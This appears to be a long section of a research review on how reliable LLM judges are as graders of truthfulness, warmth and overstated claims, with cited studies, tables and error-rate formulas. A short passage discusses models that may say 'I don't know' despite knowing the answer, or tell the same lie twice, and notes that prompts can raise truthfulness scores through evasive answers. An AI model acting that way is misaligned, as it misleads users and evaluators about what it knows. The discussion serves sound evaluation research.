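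An evaluator who ignores informativeness can draw the wrong conclusion about truthfulness. Human labelers judged the fourth model, Llama 3 70B, truthful on 36% of questions in English and 58% in Spanish. But it also gave uninformative answers, such as "I have no comment", to 2% of questions in English and 33% in Spanish. If all of those counted as truthful, then 35% of its informative answers were truthful in English and 37% in Spanish, so almost all of its apparent advantage in Spanish came from declining to answer.

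### When the judge cannot answer the question

Most LLM judges have no special training on the questions they grade, so they rely on their existing knowledge and the prompt. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each matters. Finance professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked solutions, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered every question. Three annotators graded each of the 1,200 answers, marking it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers discarded the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

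Five of the six models also served as judges. They graded with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with a human-written reference. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human verdicts, measured by kappa, both when it graded one answer at a time and when it picked the correct answer from a pair.

| Task | Had GPT-4o answered the question correctly? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
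|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| One answer | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Pair | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Pair | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

When GPT-4o judged single answers to questions it had got wrong itself, it did little better than chance without a reference, but a human-written reference largely fixed the problem. The other four judges showed broadly the same pattern. With human references, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o did without them. Comparisons along a row are safer than comparisons down a column, because kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, which can differ between the questions GPT-4o got right and those it got wrong.

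Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 graded maths better after solving each problem itself, but these results limit that finding to problems the judge can solve. When GPT-4o's own answer was wrong, using it as the reference did not improve its grading, and may have made it worse on pairs.

Whether a reference was correct mattered more than whether a person had written it. Krumdick and colleagues tested several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had verified, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with references that people had edited to be wrong. Checking a model's answer may therefore be a reasonable substitute for writing one, which is useful because each finance question and its solution took about an hour to create and verify.

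Unchecked reference answers can contain errors. MT-Bench supplies reference answers written by GPT-4 for its maths and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of them and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

### Matching an answer to a key

Judging is easier when the prompt contains the correct answer, because the judge only has to decide whether two texts agree. Han, Titericz and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) tested 54 models on this task in *Judge's Verdict*. Three people and each model scored 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to how well each matched the correct answer. Many of the answers came from systems that look up documents before replying.

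The average kappa between two people was 0.801. Han and colleagues placed 27 of the judges within or above the human range, with kappas from 0.753 to 0.813. Several of these were mid-sized models that anyone can download. Some better-known models fell below the range, including GPT-4o at 0.728 and GPT-5-chat at 0.720.

The test measures agreement with these particular annotators, so GPT-5-chat's lower kappa may mean that it awarded half marks by a different standard, not that it is worse at recognising a correct answer. The highest scores are also hard to interpret. Han and colleagues classed four judges as agreeing with people unusually consistently, but say their data can't show whether such judges are more reliable than individual people or miss subtleties that lead people to disagree.

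A judge can also agree with people on most parts of an answer but less often on the answer as a whole. *VADE* (2026) had one reviewer with a finance background and one with a legal background grade 60 answers against a reference analysis, using 632 checklist items. The judge agreed with them on 96.7% of the items (kappa 0.77) but only 81.7% of the answers (kappa 0.63). An answer had to pass every one of its roughly ten items, so a single disagreement could change the verdict. A truthfulness judge that fails an answer for one false claim has the same problem.

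If a judge's errors mostly go in one direction, they will shift the measured accuracy of the model being graded. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 88% of answers, fails 11% that people passed and passes 1% that people failed. The model's measured accuracy will then be ten points lower than if people had graded it. Judges can also differ widely from people on demanding material. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that an LLM's grades on the qualifying exam for Poland's public-procurement appeal body diverged substantially from human assessments.

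A judge may also ignore the reference answer it is given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with false ones and asked 13 judges whether other answers matched them. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 50%, and the judges mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the false reference. Detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem.

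Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges have the same weakness. Their results for older models support this, since the larger ones were no better, but their results for newer models are more encouraging. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the same test. Qwen 3 30B lost 49.3 points in its ordinary version and 13.8 in the version trained to reason before answering.

Whether a judge should follow a reference it has reason to think false depends on what the evaluator wants. The judge should follow the reference if the facts have changed since its training, as when a new champion wins a title, but following a wrong reference reproduces the error. Krumdick and colleagues saw some judges reject a wrong reference and grade the answer correctly. A judge that follows almost any reference, as GPT-5 did, does better on Lee and colleagues' task but offers less protection against faulty references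 like those in MT-Bench.

### Checking a claim against its source

Many evaluations check whether a document supports each claim instead of using an answer key. This doesn't always show whether the claim is true, because an answer can faithfully repeat an error in the document or add a true fact that the document doesn't mention.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges on the same claims with and without the source. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, where chance is 0.5, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Access to the source made a much larger difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

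Doubling balanced accuracy and subtracting 1 gives Youden's index, which is the share of the true gap between two systems that a judge's verdicts would show if its error rates were the same on both. That share is at most 17% without the source and at least 55% with it. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because even perfect general knowledge wouldn't reveal the contents of a document the judge had not been given.

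In one example, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to determine the cost. The reply looked like a careful refusal, and a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, so the reply's claim about the passages was false.

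A correct reference answer can't always replace the source. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak found that a reference helped with questions that have a single answer. For news summaries, a judge with only a reference summary scored 0.552, compared with 0.565 for a judge with neither the article nor the reference. Giving the judge the reference along with the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added, so more of the judge's complaints were unfounded. Since an article can have many good summaries, the judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

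Raters who check a claim against its source can still disagree about how far the claim may go beyond it. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, collected 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three judges compared each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. The share of claims they judged unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%. GPT-5.2 was the strictest, largely because it more readily judged that a claim exaggerated the certainty or scope of what was said in the video.

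Two people labelled samples of the claims and agreed on 87.8% of the 49 that both labelled. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, and Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute this to the model's stricter standard for overstatement. GPT-5.2 agreed with the other annotator on 94.1% of a separate sample of 101 claims. The model therefore looked too strict compared with one annotator and about right compared with the other, although the difference between the samples may explain part of this.

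The human labels can't show which estimate of unsupported claims is right. Both samples contained roughly equal numbers of claims that another judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had passed and failed, so they didn't represent the full set, in which most claims were supported. Even with a shared codebook, the two annotators disagreed on 6 of the 49 claims they both labelled, so some of GPT-5.2's extra flags may be defensible readings of borderline claims.

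Other judges have accepted citations that did not support the claims attached to them, according to research cited in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026). The paper also cites a comparison of citation checkers in which the ranking depended on what counted as an error.

### Stronger judges

Krumdick and colleagues tested judges from 2024, and newer models can answer many more questions. If judges grade well when they know the answer, they should now need reference answers less often. Norman and colleagues' results on JudgeBench support this, because Llama 3.3 70B, which Krumdick and colleagues also tested, did far worse there than the newer Claude Opus 4.6. For questions with a checkable answer, much of the gap between judging with and without a reference has probably closed.

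The gap between judges and people remains widest on questions that the best models still get wrong, which are often the questions evaluators most want to use to test a new model. A judge no stronger than the new model may fail on many of the same questions. Evaluators can try to correct for this by having people check some of the answers and estimating the judge's errors from those. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can cut the number of human-checked answers needed by more than half. An evaluation that would need 1,000 checked answers without a judge would still need at least 500 with one.

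Knowing more about a subject also doesn't settle how to interpret a hedged sentence. A judge who knew everything about joints would still have to decide whether "you may develop arthritis" is a causal claim.

### Grading honesty instead of accuracy

Facts, answer keys and sources can show that an answer is wrong, but not whether the model believed it. Lin and colleagues deliberately left belief out of their test because they thought it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model "knows" an answer that it might give under a different prompt. So they counted "I don't know" as true even when the model in some sense knew the answer. A person who says "I don't know" despite knowing the answer is lying. The test can therefore pass a dishonest answer and fail a sincerely repeated misconception.

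In experiments with different prompts, the wording significantly affected how often GPT-3 was truthful, but not how often its answers were both true and informative. The prompts that made it more truthful must therefore have worked mainly by replacing false answers with uninformative ones. A reader can't tell from an uninformative answer whether GPT-3 lacked the fact or left it out.

Human raters, like LLM judges, can't see what a model believes. If both rated the honesty of single replies, their agreement would mostly show that they had the same idea of what honesty sounds like. MASK, the test that Anthropic used, avoids this by asking the model for its belief separately. The judge then only has to decide whether two statements conflict, which is much like checking an answer against a key. The result still depends on whether the separate answer reveals the model's belief, because a model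 that tells the same lie both times will look mistaken instead of dishonest.

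## Experiments that change one feature of a text

Two replies that differ in warmth usually also differ in length, vocabulary and content, so a judge's agreement with human ratings can't show which of these affected its scores. To find out, researchers change a single feature of a text and have the judge score both versions. If the scores differ by more than the judge's usual random variation, the edit caused the difference.

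Whether an edit should change a judge's score depends on the criterion. Adding "I'm sorry you've had such a rough week" to correct advice about a medicine should change its warmth score but not its accuracy score.

Tests of position and length bias measure only whether a judge's verdicts stay the same when an irrelevant feature changes. To measure whether the verdicts also change with the quality the judge is grading, researchers need edits that alter that quality.

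### Overstated scientific claims

Chen and colleagues measured both properties in seven judges, using sentences about scientific findings. The criterion was whether a sentence claims more than its evidence supports. This criterion has little to do with warmth and covers only one part of truthfulness, but it suits the method because changing a word or two can turn a careful claim into an overstated one.

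The experiment used two kinds of edit that should change the verdict. A *scope* edit makes the claim cover more cases, and a *strength* edit makes a stronger claim about the same cases. For example, in the sentence "The method may improve performance in this basin," a scope edit replaces "this basin" with "all basins", and a strength edit deletes "may" or adds "substantially". For comparison, the experiment also included edits to formatting, register and clause order, which should not change the verdict.

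Three people reviewed 478 pairs of sentences to judge whether each edit had the intended effect, without knowing which sentence was the original or what verdict any model had given. On average, two reviewers agreed on 85% of the pairs. Chen and colleagues kept the edits that a majority judged successful, which left 246 that should change the verdict and 96 that should not.

Each judge graded the sentences on a scale, and the researchers set a cut-off for each judge that kept its verdict unchanged after at least 90% of harmless rewordings. On average, the judges changed their verdict after 5.5% of the harmless rewordings (invariance of 0.945) and 32% of the edits that introduced overstatement (sensitivity of 0.319), so they missed about two-thirds of the overstatement.

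The table shows the results by type of edit. The examples are illustrations, not items from the experiment.

| Edit | Kind | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | Scope | "some basins" becomes "all basins" | 44.5% |
| Extension to another domain | Scope | "rivers" becomes "rivers and coasts" | 44.5% |
| One observation restated as a general fact | Scope | "improved" becomes "improves" | 35.8% |
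| Wider population | Scope | "small basins" becomes "basins" | 29.9% |
| Condition removed | Strength | "when rainfall is low" disappears | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | Strength | "improves" becomes "substantially improves" | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | Strength | "may improve" becomes "improves" | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | Irrelevant | | 8.4% |
| Register changed | Irrelevant | | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | Irrelevant | | 2.9% |

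Average sensitivity was 0.383 for scope edits and 0.262 for strength edits, a gap of 0.121. All seven judges were more sensitive to scope edits, by between 0.003 and 0.222. The results for the two kinds overlap, since the judges responded to a missing condition, which is a strength edit, more often than to two of the four scope edits. Chen and colleagues found that another grouping fits the results at least as well. It separates edits to an explicit part of the claim, such as its population or conditions, from edits to words like "may" and "substantially".

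The low average probably exaggerates the problem for the best current models. Sensitivity ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of the seven judges was its developer's strongest model. The scoring procedure could also miss small differences, because a judge could lower its grade slightly without changing its verdict. One judge's grades clustered on so few values that it had only two usable cut-offs. Chen and colleagues tested four domains but don't report separate results for them, so the average could hide a large weakness in one domain.

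### Why people had to check the edits

Chen and colleagues also used a language model to screen the edits by checking whether each edited sentence claimed more than the original. The model classified 24.1% of scope edits and 8.8% of strength edits as wider claims. An early version of the procedure discarded every edit that the model didn't classify this way. It rejected 12 out of 12 strength edits, and each time the model's output identified the change but described it as unimportant. If the test had relied on this screening instead of human labels, it would have kept only the edits that models detect easily, and the judges would have looked much better.

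Edits meant to preserve meaning also need checking. To lengthen sentences, the model that wrote the edits added phrases such as "as is well known", which the human annotators pointed out is itself a claim. In 67% of a first batch of 46 padded sentences, a majority of annotators saw a difference in what was claimed. A filter for such phrases cut this to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether a more precise description changes a claim. Chen and colleagues dropped both kinds of lengthening edit, so their invariance figure does not cover length.

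An experiment on warmth would have the same difficulty. If an experimenter added "take your time" to a set of instructions, one reader might see it as harmless padding and another as kindness.

### Hedged answers and confident answers

Removing a hedge should change a verdict on whether a sentence overstates its evidence, but adding one usually should not change a verdict on whether an answer is correct. For example, "I'm not sure, but the capital of Australia is Canberra" still gives the right answer.

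*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges on 2,000 answers to factual questions. Each answer came in three versions: plain, with an expression of confidence such as "I am confident that", and with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". The judges saw a reference answer and labeled each answer correct or incorrect. The table shows how often they accepted GPT-4's correct answers.

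| Judge | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Confident wording did not make any of these judges more likely to accept an answer, but hedging made two of them much less likely to. GPT-4o rejected more correct answers and more wrong answers when they contained hedges, so it had become stricter in general. Its accuracy across all 2,000 answers fell from about 90% to 80%.

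Nine people graded a sample of 100 answers, with three people assigned to each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. They too had the reference answers, so they mostly had to check whether each answer matched its reference. People without a reference may be easier to sway. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which a confident tone increased readers' trust even in wrong answers.

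These judges are now old, but the results don't show that newer models are consistently better. Hedging barely affected GPT-4 Turbo, which came out before GPT-4o. An evaluator can easily test a current judge by adding hedges to answers already known to be correct.

The two experiments show why a single measure of how easily verdicts change would be useless. GPT-4o changed its verdict too often when someone added a hedge to GPT-4's correct answers (20% of them), and Chen and colleagues' judges changed theirs too rarely when someone removed a hedge (21% of sentences). The models and tasks differed, so one judge might not make both mistakes, but training a judge to ignore hedges could fix the first problem and worsen the second.

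Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, found a penalty for hedging in a less clear-cut setting. Seven models scored answers to job interview questions, each written in a hedged and a confident version with the same content. Confident answers averaged 3.28 out of 5 and hedged ones 2.61, a drop of 20%. The abstract gives 25.6%, which is roughly the gap divided by the lower score. The researchers treat the drop as bias, partly because women tend to hedge more than men in interviews.

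Their case is strong if the score is meant to measure what a candidate knows, but weaker if it includes communication, because an employer might reasonably want direct answers. The researchers also looked at the models' explanations for their final decisions. These criticized a lack of detail in 60 of 66 interviews with hedged answers and 53 of 66 with confident ones. The difference is small, but it could mean that hedging sometimes made the same content seem less detailed.

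### Tone and emotion

*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists "sentiment bias" among the known faults of LLM judges: a judge may rate a text higher because its wording is polite or emotional. The size of the effect is uncertain, and in one large experiment it was small.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had seven judges score answers to 4,500 questions from 1 to 10, then changed the framing of the answers while keeping their factual content. They report detailed results for Llama 3.1 8B, whose scores fell by only 0.07 points on average when the tone was more negative. More scholarly wording, which the researchers classed as positive sentiment, raised its scores by about 0.17, but neither edit tested the effect of friendliness.

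Statements about the answer had much larger effects. A note saying that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the score by 1.56 points, and one saying that most had found it helpful also lowered the score, by about 0.46. Claiming that the answer had been "carefully revised and professionally refined" raised the score by about 0.78. Stronger judges had similar but smaller biases. Across all the negative edits, Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by an average of 0.85 points and GPT-4.1 by 0.36.

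Xu and colleagues also looked for these biases inside three of the models. A model represents a text as a list of numbers, called its hidden state. They found that certain negative edits shifted this state in a particular direction. Applying the same shift to an unedited answer's state lowered its score, and reversing the shift for an edited answer largely restored its score. Random shifts of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect. The penalties therefore reflect a systematic pattern in how the models process such cues.

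A warmth or empathy judge should measure tone, among other things, and judges do respond to large differences in it. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) compares empathetic replies with short, neutral ones. LLM judges agreed almost perfectly with people about which reply was more empathetic. An automatic warmth measure called the SW score disagreed with people in most cases, even though the comparison was easy.

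But the empathetic replies were also much longer, so a judge that rated every longer reply as more empathetic would have done well too. A stricter test would compare replies of equal length, some with sympathy and some with extra practical detail, and ask people which ones they found warmer.

### When one criterion affects another

If a judge scores a response for both accuracy and warmth, a friendly tone could raise both scores through a halo effect. High correlations between the scores suggest this but don't prove it, as with the experts' empathy ratings.

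*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) studied four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. The judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. In results averaged across the judges, most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. Conciseness was less correlated with the other criteria, but had little influence on the overall verdict.

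Feuer and colleagues also tested how well the five scores explained the verdict. They fitted a model of the form

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε

where o is the overall verdict, each f is the score on one criterion, each β is the weight that the criterion seems to carry, and ε is what the scores leave unexplained. A second version allowed for curves and for interactions between criteria. In that version, the scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 55% in GPT-3.5 Turbo's. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they explained 29% when the model reasoned first and only 10–13% when it did not.

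Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't apply the criteria they have been given. This is plausible for DeepSeek, but the percentage of variation explained is an imperfect measure of whether a judge applies the criteria. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion should count for the request at hand, since safety matters more for a medical question than for a poem. The statistical model used the same weights for every request, so even a judge that followed this instruction perfectly would leave some variation unexplained. A high percentage isn't necessarily good either, because a judge that formed one general impression and copied it into all five scores would reach 100%.

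Experiments that keep the reply fixed give more direct evidence. According to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a judge's verdict on one criterion can depend on which other criteria it scores at the same time. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that judges tend, especially in creative writing, to give similar scores on different criteria even when a text is objectively weaker on some of them.

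Scoring each criterion in a separate request is a simple but partial remedy for halo. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had judges score Brazilian exam essays on five skills, and measured halo as the correlation that remained among the five scores after accounting for the essay's overall quality and the judge's strictness. The median correlation across six inexpensive judges fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when they scored the skills separately, though one of the six did not improve.

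Separate scoring may matter less for rankings. When Feuer and colleagues tried it, the scores changed considerably but the chatbots' ranking stayed about the same.

It isn't clear that judges have a worse halo effect than people. Sunkavalli's planned analysis suggested that they did, but it compared judges on Portuguese essays with people on English ones. A follow-up used two sets of English essays. On the first set, the judges' median correlation was 0.19, and the two trained human raters' correlations were 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the judges' median was 0.37, and the raters' correlations were 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli still regards the question as open, because the result changed so much with the method and the follow-up wasn't in the original plan.

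### Do detailed criteria help?

In *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2024), Murugadoss and colleagues tested whether defining each criterion more carefully would prevent these problems. They gave judges increasingly detailed instructions, but the judges' agreement with people improved only a little. For some aspects of writing quality, people's ratings matched perplexity more closely than they matched the judges' ratings. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model and requires no instructions.

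Results for exam grading are more encouraging. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small, cheap judges gave the same scores as expensive ones when both had a rubric listing what a good answer contains. The choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges disagreed more.

The two findings are compatible. Nearly all the benefit in the exam study came from the official answer, which gave judges facts to look for. A longer definition of coherence or warmth doesn't give them such facts. Concrete questions, such as whether a reply acknowledges the user's feelings, are closer to an exam rubric.

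### How agreement tests can miss the problem

A judge that relies on surface features can still agree with human labels if the labels correlate with those features. Chen and colleagues measured how far this is possible in public datasets used to test judges. They trained simple statistical predictors on answer length, on counts of features such as punctuation, digits and hedging words, and on short sequences of characters. The predictors had no access to facts or evidence and did not use a language model to interpret the text.

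Shown two answers, the best of these predictors picked the one that the dataset preferred 55% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Chen and colleagues say the range covers five datasets, but one of the five contains ratings of single answers, so it comes from four:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Correct from surface features |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Dataset's builders | 54.7% |
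| RewardBench | Dataset's builders | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Dataset's builders | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |

For comparison, GPT-4 agreed with MT-Bench voters 85% of the time when Zheng and colleagues left out ties. The surface predictor's accuracy is about halfway between chance and that figure, though the comparison is rough because the predictor was trained on other MT-Bench examples and GPT-4 was not. A predictor trained on one dataset did much worse on another, so it had mostly learned quirks of particular datasets.

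Cues such as length are hard to remove from a benchmark, as RewardBench shows. According to Chen and colleagues, it limited the length of the preferred answers to keep judges from succeeding by choosing the longer answer. As a result, choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench does better because it presents each pair in several styles, which makes style a poor guide to the correct answer.

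The MT-Bench result is consistent with careful voting. A longer answer may have won because it was more complete, and character sequences can carry some meaning. The predictor may also have learned to recognise the style of the weaker chatbots. But a judge could match some of the votes by using the same cues, without assessing the content.

### From edited texts to real conversations

Controlled edits separate features that tend to occur together in ordinary text. This helps show which features influence a judge's verdicts, but it makes the edits a poor way to estimate how often the judge will be wrong in practice. In the experiment with hedged answers, researchers added hedges to correct and incorrect answers alike, so the hedges carried no information about correctness. But a well-calibrated chatbot hedges more when it is likely to be wrong. A judge without a reference answer might therefore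 be right more often if it marks down hedged replies than if it ignores hedging, even though it would fail the experiment.

The effect on an average score also depends on how common the feature is. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for GPT-4's correct answers was 19 percentage points lower when they contained a hedge. If one correct answer in twenty contained a hedge, the acceptance rate across all correct answers would fall by about one point.

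Edited sentences can also be awkward. One item in the hedging experiment reads, "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds." People checked these sentences for naturalness, but a judge may still react to the phrasing instead of the confidence it expresses. Chen and colleagues also kept only edits on which a majority of annotators agreed, which can make a test unrepresentative because real text contains many borderline claims on which people would disagree.

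The warmth of a reply is harder to edit than the certainty of a scientific claim. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can measure a quality only if someone can change it with a small, well-defined edit, such as deleting "may" from a claim. Warmth often comes from remembering what the user said earlier, choosing what to leave out, or knowing when to stop offering sympathy. Changing any of these alters the content of the reply, and sometimes the rest of the conversation, because a user who feels dismissed will write something different next.

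## How a judge's errors change a study's conclusion

Studies that use an LLM judge usually report a rate, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are truthful, or a difference between two rates. The judge's errors can make a real difference look smaller or make a difference appear where none exists, depending on which answers it gets wrong.

### From the true rate to the reported rate

Suppose a judge labels each answer truthful or untruthful. Its *sensitivity* is the share of truthful answers that it passes, and its *specificity* is the share of untruthful answers that it fails. Doctors use the same two terms for diagnostic tests. (The construct sensitivity in the editing experiments is a different quantity, because it concerns changes of verdict.)

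If a proportion p of the answers are truthful, the judge rightly passes p × sensitivity of all the answers and wrongly passes (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). The pass rate it reports is the sum:

observed pass rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 would give a chatbot that is truthful 70% of the time a score of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. The score is nearly right only because the two kinds of error almost cancel out at this rate. The same judge would give 83% to a chatbot that is truthful 90% of the time, and 48% to one that is truthful 40% of the time.

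The formula can also take this form:

observed pass rate = (1 − specificity) + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The last bracket is Youden's index. If a judge makes errors at the same rates on both chatbots, it multiplies the true gap between them by this number. Here the index is 0.7, so if two chatbots are truthful 60% and 70% of the time, the judge rates 62% and 69% of their answers as truthful. The better chatbot still scores higher, but a study needs about twice as many answers to detect the smaller gap.

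### Errors that differ between groups

Now suppose that both chatbots are truthful 70% of the time, but one is warmer, and the judge more often accepts a falsehood when it comes with sympathy. The judge's specificity is 0.80 for the ordinary chatbot and 0.65 for the warm one. The ordinary chatbot scores 69%, as before, and the warm one scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 73.5%. The study would report that warmth improved truthfulness by 4.5 points when it had no effect.

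Differential error can also reverse a real effect. In the last row of the table, the warm chatbot is 5 points less truthful but appears slightly more truthful. Sensitivity is 0.9 throughout.

| | True rates | Specificity | Reported rates | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error, real gap | 60% and 70% | 0.80 for both | 62% and 69% | 7 points |
| Differential error, no real gap | 70% ordinary, 70% warm | 0.80 ordinary, 0.65 warm | 69% and 73.5% | 4.5 points in favour of warm |
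| Differential error, real decline | 70% ordinary, 65% warm | 0.80 ordinary, 0.65 warm | 69% and 70.75% | 1.75 points in favour of warm |

With these error rates, the warm chatbot would have to be more than 8 points less truthful before the study showed any decline.

Collecting more answers doesn't remove the false 4.5-point gap. With 1,000 answers from each chatbot, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the gap would probably just reach statistical significance. With 10,000 answers each, it would be highly significant. A confidence interval accounts for sampling error, but not for a judge that treats the two chatbots' answers differently.

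### How often conclusions change

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change conclusions in social science. They collected 37 labelling tasks with human labels, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models labelled the same texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

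The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted the model-based conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human-based one.

| Source of labels | Found a difference that human labels did not | Missed a difference | Found it in the wrong direction | Overall risk of a wrong conclusion |
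|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk of a wrong conclusion gives equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels show a difference and those where they don't. Even for the best models, this risk was almost one third.

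Random labels rarely produced a false difference because their errors fell equally on both groups. GPT-4o's labels were far more accurate, yet they produced false differences three times as often. This suggests that many of its errors fell unequally on the two groups. Baumann and colleagues also compared the models' labels with simulated labels that were equally accurate but had random errors. On several tasks, the models' labels led to wrong conclusions more often.

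Highly accurate labels did not guarantee correct conclusions. On one task, a model's labels had an F1 score of 93% but led to the wrong conclusion on half the hypotheses. On another, the F1 score was 96% and the risk of a wrong conclusion was 16%.

The choice of model and prompt could change nearly any result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt found a significant one. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination failed to find it for 98.1% of hypotheses, and at least one reversed it for 68.3%. For nearly all the hypotheses, some other combination gave the right answer. Baumann and colleagues call any wrong conclusion that results from such choices *LLM hacking*, whether it is deliberate or accidental. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until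 one gives a significant result.

Those percentages describe the worst of at least 90 combinations, some of which used very small models that a careful researcher would avoid. Using only the seven strongest models, researchers could still produce a false difference for 69.7% of hypotheses and hide a real one for 68.1%. No style of prompt was reliably safer. Giving examples or more detailed instructions had little effect on the average risk, although changing the prompt could alter a particular result.

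The 31% figure also needs caution. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the study counts this as a wrong conclusion, even though the two results are almost the same. Error rates were highest near the 0.05 threshold, where they approached 70%. The result from the human labels is also only an estimate from a sample, so it can be wrong too. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

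Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the effect was off by 40% on average, and it was within 10% of the human-based figure in only 2.7% of cases. A study that reports how many points a chatbot gained or lost depends on this kind of estimate.

### A method that two judges scored in opposite directions

Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested several methods meant to make a model more truthful without retraining it. One of them, TRACE-LD, is a small trained add-on that adjusts the model's choice of words as it writes. Llama 3 8B answered 100 questions from TruthfulQA with and without the add-on, and judges assessed what share of the answers were both truthful and informative.

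| Judge | Without TRACE-LD | With TRACE-LD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, default prompt | 59% | 60% | +1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt with a rubric | 83% | 80% | −3 |
| Qwen 235B | 70% | 49% | −21 |

With 100 questions, the first two changes are small enough to be chance, but the 21-point drop is too large for that. On all 817 questions, Sun reports a change of −2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to +1.1.

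A difference in strictness between the judges can't explain the table, because Qwen passed 11 more of the ordinary answers than Llama did under its default prompt, but 11 fewer of the TRACE-LD answers. A judge with the same error rates on both sets can shrink the true gap between them but can't reverse it. If both judges had met that condition, Qwen's result would require a true loss of about 21 points or more, and Llama couldn't have scored that loss as a small gain. At least one judge must therefore have had different error rates on the two sets, and only human labels for the same answers could show which.

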